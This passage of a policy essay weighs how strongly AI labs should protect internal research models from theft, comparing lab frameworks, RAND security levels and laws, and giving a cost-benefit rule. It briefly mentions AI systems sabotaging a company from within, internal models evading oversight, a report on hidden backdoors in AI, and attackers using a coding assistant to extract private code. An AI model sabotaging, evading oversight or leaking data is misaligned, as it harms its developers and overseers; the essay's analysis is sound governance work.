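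| OpenAI ("High") | The model is worth as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's own list of controls |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has defined adequate protection |

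Google recommends more security for AI research than for any other risk in its framework. For models that could seriously help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, it recommends only "level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It worries that a thief could use a research model to build more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. For the first AI research threshold, it recommends only SL3 because, in line with the complementary-assets view, it expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Once a model can automate a whole team, it recommends SL4, even though this would hinder innovation, because it expects that a thief with enough compute could soon develop far more powerful systems.

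Google may accept a lower level than these recommendations if that matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the specific measures. The SL3 threshold probably doesn't apply yet, since Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026.

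Under Anthropic's standard for the industry, a developer whose model passes the company's threshold should be able to argue convincingly that stealing the weights wouldn't make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protection would set the pace of development. It makes an exception if it is clearly ahead, meaning that it has or will soon have a model past the threshold and no competitor is close. It would then delay development until it met the standard, unless it lost its lead.

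Anthropic's plan for itself is less specific about theft. The company promises ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. It also promises to keep central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would check for security threats and suspicious behaviour. The logs could help to catch a thief, but they would also put much of the know-how that RAND advises companies to divide in one place. Anthropic has begun to restrict some information internally. Until July 2026, it promised to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents may be too sensitive to circulate widely.

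The SL4 recommendation may soon apply to Anthropic, which said in its filing to go public that it might soon reach the threshold. Theft was not always central to the company's thinking about AI research. In May 2025, it decided not to require protection against sophisticated insiders at a lower threshold, saying that the main danger at that level was AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

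OpenAI doesn't use RAND's levels. Its "High" controls include encryption, limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits, but it doesn't rank the attackers those controls should stop. OpenAI says it requires them at "High" because waiting until "Critical" to invest in security would be too late. At "Critical", it worries that capabilities and risks would grow faster than it could oversee them. The framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier.

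A halt at "Critical" can be short. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for releasing it. The latest version of the framework appears to be version 2, from April 2025, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it would revise. In late September OpenAI was still working on rules for the safety documents it wants before large training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

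### Legal duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the law as passed in September 2025, the framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those internal risks.

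The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it state which kinds of attacker they intend to stop. They also agree to protect unreleased weights, control the internal tools that give access to them, guard against insiders and test their defences. Neither California nor the Code requires developers to meet a set security level like RAND's.

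In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. According to the framework, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses controls such as approval by more than one person. It also screens staff and, by default, restricts outgoing connections from the systems that run its models. These protections would cover a research model that OpenAI never released. The framework's risk assessments apply mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight. They cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but have no category for the theft of research capacity.

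European law is less clear about a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act's preamble says that model providers' duties should not apply to models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service. But it adds that models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

### Capability, compute and training data

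The three developers' thresholds depend on what a model can do or on how much AI has sped up research, not on what the model learned from. The laws mainly use the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of more than 10^26 operations in California and more than 10^25 for the EU to presume systemic risk. Of all these rules, only RAND's ISL2 measure depends on the content of the training data, and no company has to follow it.

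If a lab trained only one of two equally capable models on its experiment records, the developers' thresholds would assign both the same security level, although a thief could learn the lab's methods only from the one trained on the records. Google, for example, trained its customised Gemini on internal engineering data, but that training would not by itself raise the security level that Google's framework recommends. Google may well protect the model more strictly anyway, since it describes its recommended levels as minimums and says its actual security often exceeds them.

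Rules based on capability also take time to apply. Google's first threshold concerns a model that has already accelerated AI progress, so the evidence appears only after staff have used the model for a while. Google also ties its main capability assessment to a model's first release outside the company. A model that stays in-house has no such release to trigger the assessment, although Google runs lighter checks during development. A developer could apply a rule like RAND's from the first day, because it knows what is in its training data before training starts.

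## Which view should set the protection level?

A lab has to choose a security level for an internal research model before anyone knows how much research capacity a copy would carry. It can choose without settling which view is right. Extra protection is justified if the portability view is likely enough to be true and the loss would be large enough if it were.

### A rule for deciding

Let p be the probability that a copy carries the lab's research capacity. Let L be the loss from a theft if it does, and l the smaller loss if it doesn't, since the thief would still have a capable model. A higher security level cuts the probability of theft by d and costs C. It is worth having if

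d × (pL + (1 − p)l) > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 0.1, L is 100, l is 10 and C is 3. If p is 0.5, a theft would cost 55 on average, so the higher level would save 5.5 and cost 3. The saving equals the cost when p is about 0.22. In this example, a lab should therefore pay for the higher level even if it gives the portability view only a one in four chance of being right.

The result depends on the other numbers as much as on p.

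| Change to the example | The higher level pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| The level costs twice as much (C = 6) | 0.56 |
| The level cuts the probability of theft by only 0.02 | It never pays |
| The loss with research capacity is three times as large (L = 300) | 0.07 |
| The loss without research capacity is four times as large (l = 40) | It always pays |

In the last case, which may be common, even someone certain of the complementary-assets view should choose the higher level. Sella Nevo, who helped write both of RAND's security scales, said in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he worries most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible. This danger doesn't depend on research capacity, and it doesn't shrink when the lab trains a better model a few months later. For a model that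 is also very good at cyberattacks, this danger alone may justify strong protection.

The formula treats research capacity as all or nothing, although a copy would more likely carry only part of it. If the loss is proportional to the share carried, the expected share can replace p and the threshold stays the same. If most of the harm comes only when the thief overtakes the lab, p should be the probability that it does.

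### The case for caution

A lab can relax a control that proves unnecessary, but it can't recall a stolen file. Delaney and colleagues similarly distinguish theft from harm done with a model inside the company, because theft takes the model entirely out of the developer's control. The lab's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply to the stolen copy.

The lab may also learn of the theft very late. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. The attackers, probably working for Russian intelligence, hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software, then chose more than 200 organisations to spy on. They had access for about 14 months before they were detected. A lab that waited for signs of an intrusion before raising its security could be more than a year too late.

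However, irreversibility is a stronger argument for guarding against misuse than for protecting research capacity. A copy loses its research value as other models catch up, but a model that could help build a weapon remains dangerous. A lab also can't recover the time it loses to unnecessary security.

The second argument for caution is that strong security takes years to build. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda for the whole field, estimates that AI labs could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three. SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. A lab that started work on SL4 in July 2026 would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2029, so it has to choose a level for the models it will have by then. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years. The trend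 may not last, but p for today's model is a poor guide to p for the model that the finished defences will protect.

Long lead times are a reason to start work before the evidence arrives. Suppose a lab puts p at 0.15. With the original numbers, the higher level would save 2.35 and cost 3, so the lab should not commit to all of it. But suppose it can spend 0.5 now on designs and staff vetting, and will learn which view is right before it has to spend the other 2.5. If a copy would carry research capacity, finishing the work saves 10 for 2.5 more, a net gain of 7.5. If it wouldn't, finishing saves only 1, so the lab stops. The plan's expected value is 0.15 × 7.5 − 0.5, or about 0.6, and it is positive at any p above roughly 0.07.

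Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same case without the arithmetic. They advise organisations that might need the upper levels to start early on buildings, personnel programmes and supply chains to keep their options open. The example does assume that clear evidence arrives in time.

### Many secrets in one file

A company-wide assistant can also cause leaks at companies that aren't AI labs. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google, gives the example of a trading company whose teams keep their strategies secret from one another. But the company trains a coding assistant on everyone's code so that it learns the in-house software libraries.

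A pooled model (one trained on several teams' secrets) also helps a thief, because one theft can take the place of several. If a lab has five compartments and a thief has a one in ten chance of breaking into each, the chance of getting all five is one in 100,000, assuming the attempts are independent. The chance of stealing a model trained on the secrets from all five might still be one in ten.

These figures exaggerate the difference. An intruder who has beaten one compartment's defences has probably learned something about the others, and the model will have lost much of what it read. Pooling may not raise the average amount stolen, because the thief can also expect to get a tenth of the separate compartments. But it makes one thief far more likely to get everything, and a complete set of methods may be worth more than its parts would be separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want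 compartments because a thief with only a subset of the lab's methods can't fully replicate what the lab can do.

### The costs of too much protection

Strict security slows research whether or not anyone attempts a theft. If a theft would shorten the lab's lead by six months, and a higher protection level lowers the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points, that level saves an average of 0.6 months of lead a year. A 5 per cent slowdown loses the same 0.6 months of progress a year, so if the higher level slowed research by more than that, it would lose more of the lead than it protected. A slowdown also helps every competitor, whereas a theft helps only the thief and anyone the thief sells to.

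Some of the burden falls on staff. Gekker and colleagues support much deeper background checks at AI labs, but warn that overly restrictive ones can slow research, leave important work dependent on a few people and put off talented applicants. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI systems, adds that many security measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which keep companies from adopting them. If staff work around a demanding level, it may have a high C and a low d.

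Even if extra protection for the weights passes the test, the money might do more good elsewhere. With p at 0.5, the higher level in the example costs 3 and saves 5.5. Suppose that spending the 3 on staff screening and tighter access to code would instead cut the chance of losing the lab's research documents by 0.2. If losing them would cost 40, this saves 8. Such a result is more likely if the complementary-assets view is right, because more of the lab's advantage then lies outside the weights. *AI Integrity* calls the protection of algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped", so labs may also still have cheap ways to improve it.

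Weights are easier and cheaper to protect well than documents. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and possibly harder. But once the weights are secure, a thief may go after scattered documents instead. L should therefore count only what a stolen copy of the model adds to what the thief could steal anyway.

Some measures achieve so much with so little expense or disruption that the choice between the two arguments hardly matters. Nevo asks listeners to imagine a company where 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent confident that any given one of them won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 64 per cent. With ten such employees it is 18 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration. Most researchers can use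 a model without being able to copy its weights, so a lab can reduce the number of people with access to them without disrupting research much. The two views differ mainly on the more expensive or disruptive measures that come later.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a lab is doing. Delaney and colleagues quote a 2025 finding that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments", and some internal models may never get the outside testing that comes with a release. They propose giving regulators details of the defences against insiders in a confidential annex and publishing a summary of how the company prevents its models from misbehaving. Gekker and colleagues suggest vetted assessors and several tiers of disclosure, and say that a company's wish to protect its secrets should not limit what assessors examine. Each assessor is another person who could leak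 something, but testing a model and inspecting its safeguards doesn't usually require taking away a copy.

### Who pays and who loses

The company pays for most of the security, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Gekker and colleagues therefore expect companies to spend too little, since each extra layer of protection costs more than the last and much of the benefit goes to national security. Suppose the company in the example pays the full price of 3 but bears only a third of any loss. The higher level would then be worthwhile for the company only if p exceeded 0.89, although it is worthwhile for society as a whole at 0.22. So two people who agree about research capacity could recommend very different levels, depending on whose losses they count.

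Their remedies include public funding, government contracts that reward verified security, and minimum requirements for all labs, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind a careless one. They also want government hackers to test the labs' defences, since intelligence agencies know attack methods that private testers don't.

American officials have treated the theft of AI technology as a national security problem under two administrations. According to Gekker and colleagues, a national security memorandum of October 2024 made protecting American AI from foreign spies official policy and called it a "top-tier intelligence priority". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation. But the government has not made clear what it would do if someone stole a model's weights, and no office is responsible for working that out.

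The experts behind the agenda rated a national strategy to deter such theft as their most important priority. A credible threat of sanctions could make theft less likely without slowing researchers. Deterrence could also backfire, because publicly naming certain AI systems as strategic assets shows adversaries which ones are worth stealing.

The agenda draws on more than 20 experts, but it isn't independent of RAND's work because three of its contributors also helped write RAND's insight scale. Three other contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. The agenda also doesn't settle the main practical question, which is when each security level applies. It calls for standards to define this, but nobody has written them yet.

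### Four rules for setting the level

A standard could base the protection level on a model's capability, its training data or the resources of the likely thief. A lab could also keep its most sensitive insights out of training and have the model look them up when needed. The table applies each rule to three imaginary models.

| Rule | Strong researcher, trained only on public data | Weaker model, trained on secret experiment records | Strong researcher that looks up the secret records |
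|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | High | Low | High |
| Most sensitive training data | Low | High | Low |
| Likely thief's resources | Depends on the thief | Depends on the thief | Depends on the thief |
| Secrets supplied at run time | Needs another rule | Not allowed | High for the records, but the weights need another rule |

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already set their thresholds mainly by **capability**, and Gekker and colleagues also say that protection should match what a system can do. This approach relies on the assumption that a model can do elsewhere what it does in the lab. That is the portability view applied to general skill, and the evidence supports it fairly well for coding and other work that a program can check. To apply this approach, labs must test their models repeatedly. As models improve, more of them will also cross any fixed threshold, and strict security will spread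 to most of the lab's work.

A rule that sets protection by capability overprotects a model whose performance depends on the lab's logs and staff, and underprotects a mediocre model that has memorised a valuable method. The rule can also take effect too late. If a lab waits for a model to cross the threshold before it starts building SL4 defences, the model will be two or three years old by the time they are ready. The lab could avoid the delay by acting on a forecast of capability, but it would then be spending heavily on the basis of a prediction.

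Setting the level by the **most sensitive training data** would follow government practice. Under what American officials call derivative classification, a memo that draws on a secret document becomes secret too. RAND's scale has a similar measure at ISL4, where the operating system marks any document that draws on another compartment's material and restricts where it can go. Applying this rule to models assumes the strictest form of the portability view, in which everything used in training is present in the weights.

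Such a rule is easy to apply, but it can become very burdensome. One secret memo among trillions of training tokens may leave no trace in the weights, yet it would raise the whole model to the memo's level, and everyone who used the model would need clearance for that level. If the lab trained its next model on this one's output, the new model would inherit the level, and after a few generations every model might have it. The rule also gives a low level to a highly capable research model with no secrets in its training data, although a thief could make good use of that model.

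A lab could relax the rule by limiting how much a model can learn from any one secret. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* proposes formal guarantees of such a limit. They suit the trading company, which wants its assistant to learn the shared libraries but not the strategies. They are less useful to an AI lab that wants its model to learn the secret methods.

On the complementary-assets view, a stolen copy is worth only as much as the thief's chips, data and staff allow, so the likely thief's resources matter most in setting the protection level. A lab that took this view would accept some risk from criminals and concentrate on rivals and well-equipped states. It would need to know who is trying to break in and how much computing power they have. Governments hold much of that information, and private labs have little access to it.

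The rule has two weaknesses. A lab can't safely ignore a poorly equipped thief, who could sell the copy to someone better equipped. Also, the resources needed to steal a model differ from those needed to use it. A state with excellent hackers may have few AI chips, while a rival developer with a million chips may have no experience of espionage. Information about likely thieves is more useful for estimating L and d than for setting the protection level directly.

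Supplying **secrets at run time** keeps the most valuable methods out of the weights. The lab stores them separately, and the harness fetches what a job needs after checking that the user may see it. RAND recommends a version of this at ISL3 for computing jobs in general, in which the system assembles the sensitive parts only while the job runs and then removes them or restricts access. A copy of the weights alone would not contain the secrets stored this way, so the complementary-assets view would be true for them.

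This approach reduces performance by an unknown amount, and reading long documents for every job uses more inference compute. Confidential computing can help protect the material in use by running the model in an isolated part of the chip that keeps its data encrypted in memory. According to Gekker and colleagues, most current work on confidential computing covers running models rather than training them.

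This approach can't protect knowledge that the lab can't write down. Judgement that a model acquired through reinforcement learning is in its weights, and nobody can move it to a document store. Secrets can also get back into the weights if the lab trains its next model on records of sessions in which the current model looked them up. The store itself becomes a target, and so does any assistant with broad access to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2025 that attackers could use GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, to extract private source code from repositories it could read. An intruder who copied both the weights and the store would have the model's judgement as well as the lab's written secrets.

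These rules work better in combination. Capability can set a minimum level, which covers a strong model with no secrets in it. Sensitive training data can then raise that level but never lower it, though the lab should ignore material too minor to matter. A lab that keeps its few most valuable methods out of training and supplies them only at run time would seldom have to move a model that everyone uses to the top level. In choosing those methods, the lab could consider factors suggested by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including how easily a method transfers to other systems and how long it will stay valuable. A compact training technique that works on any model and that nobody else is close to finding should be among the first kept out of training.
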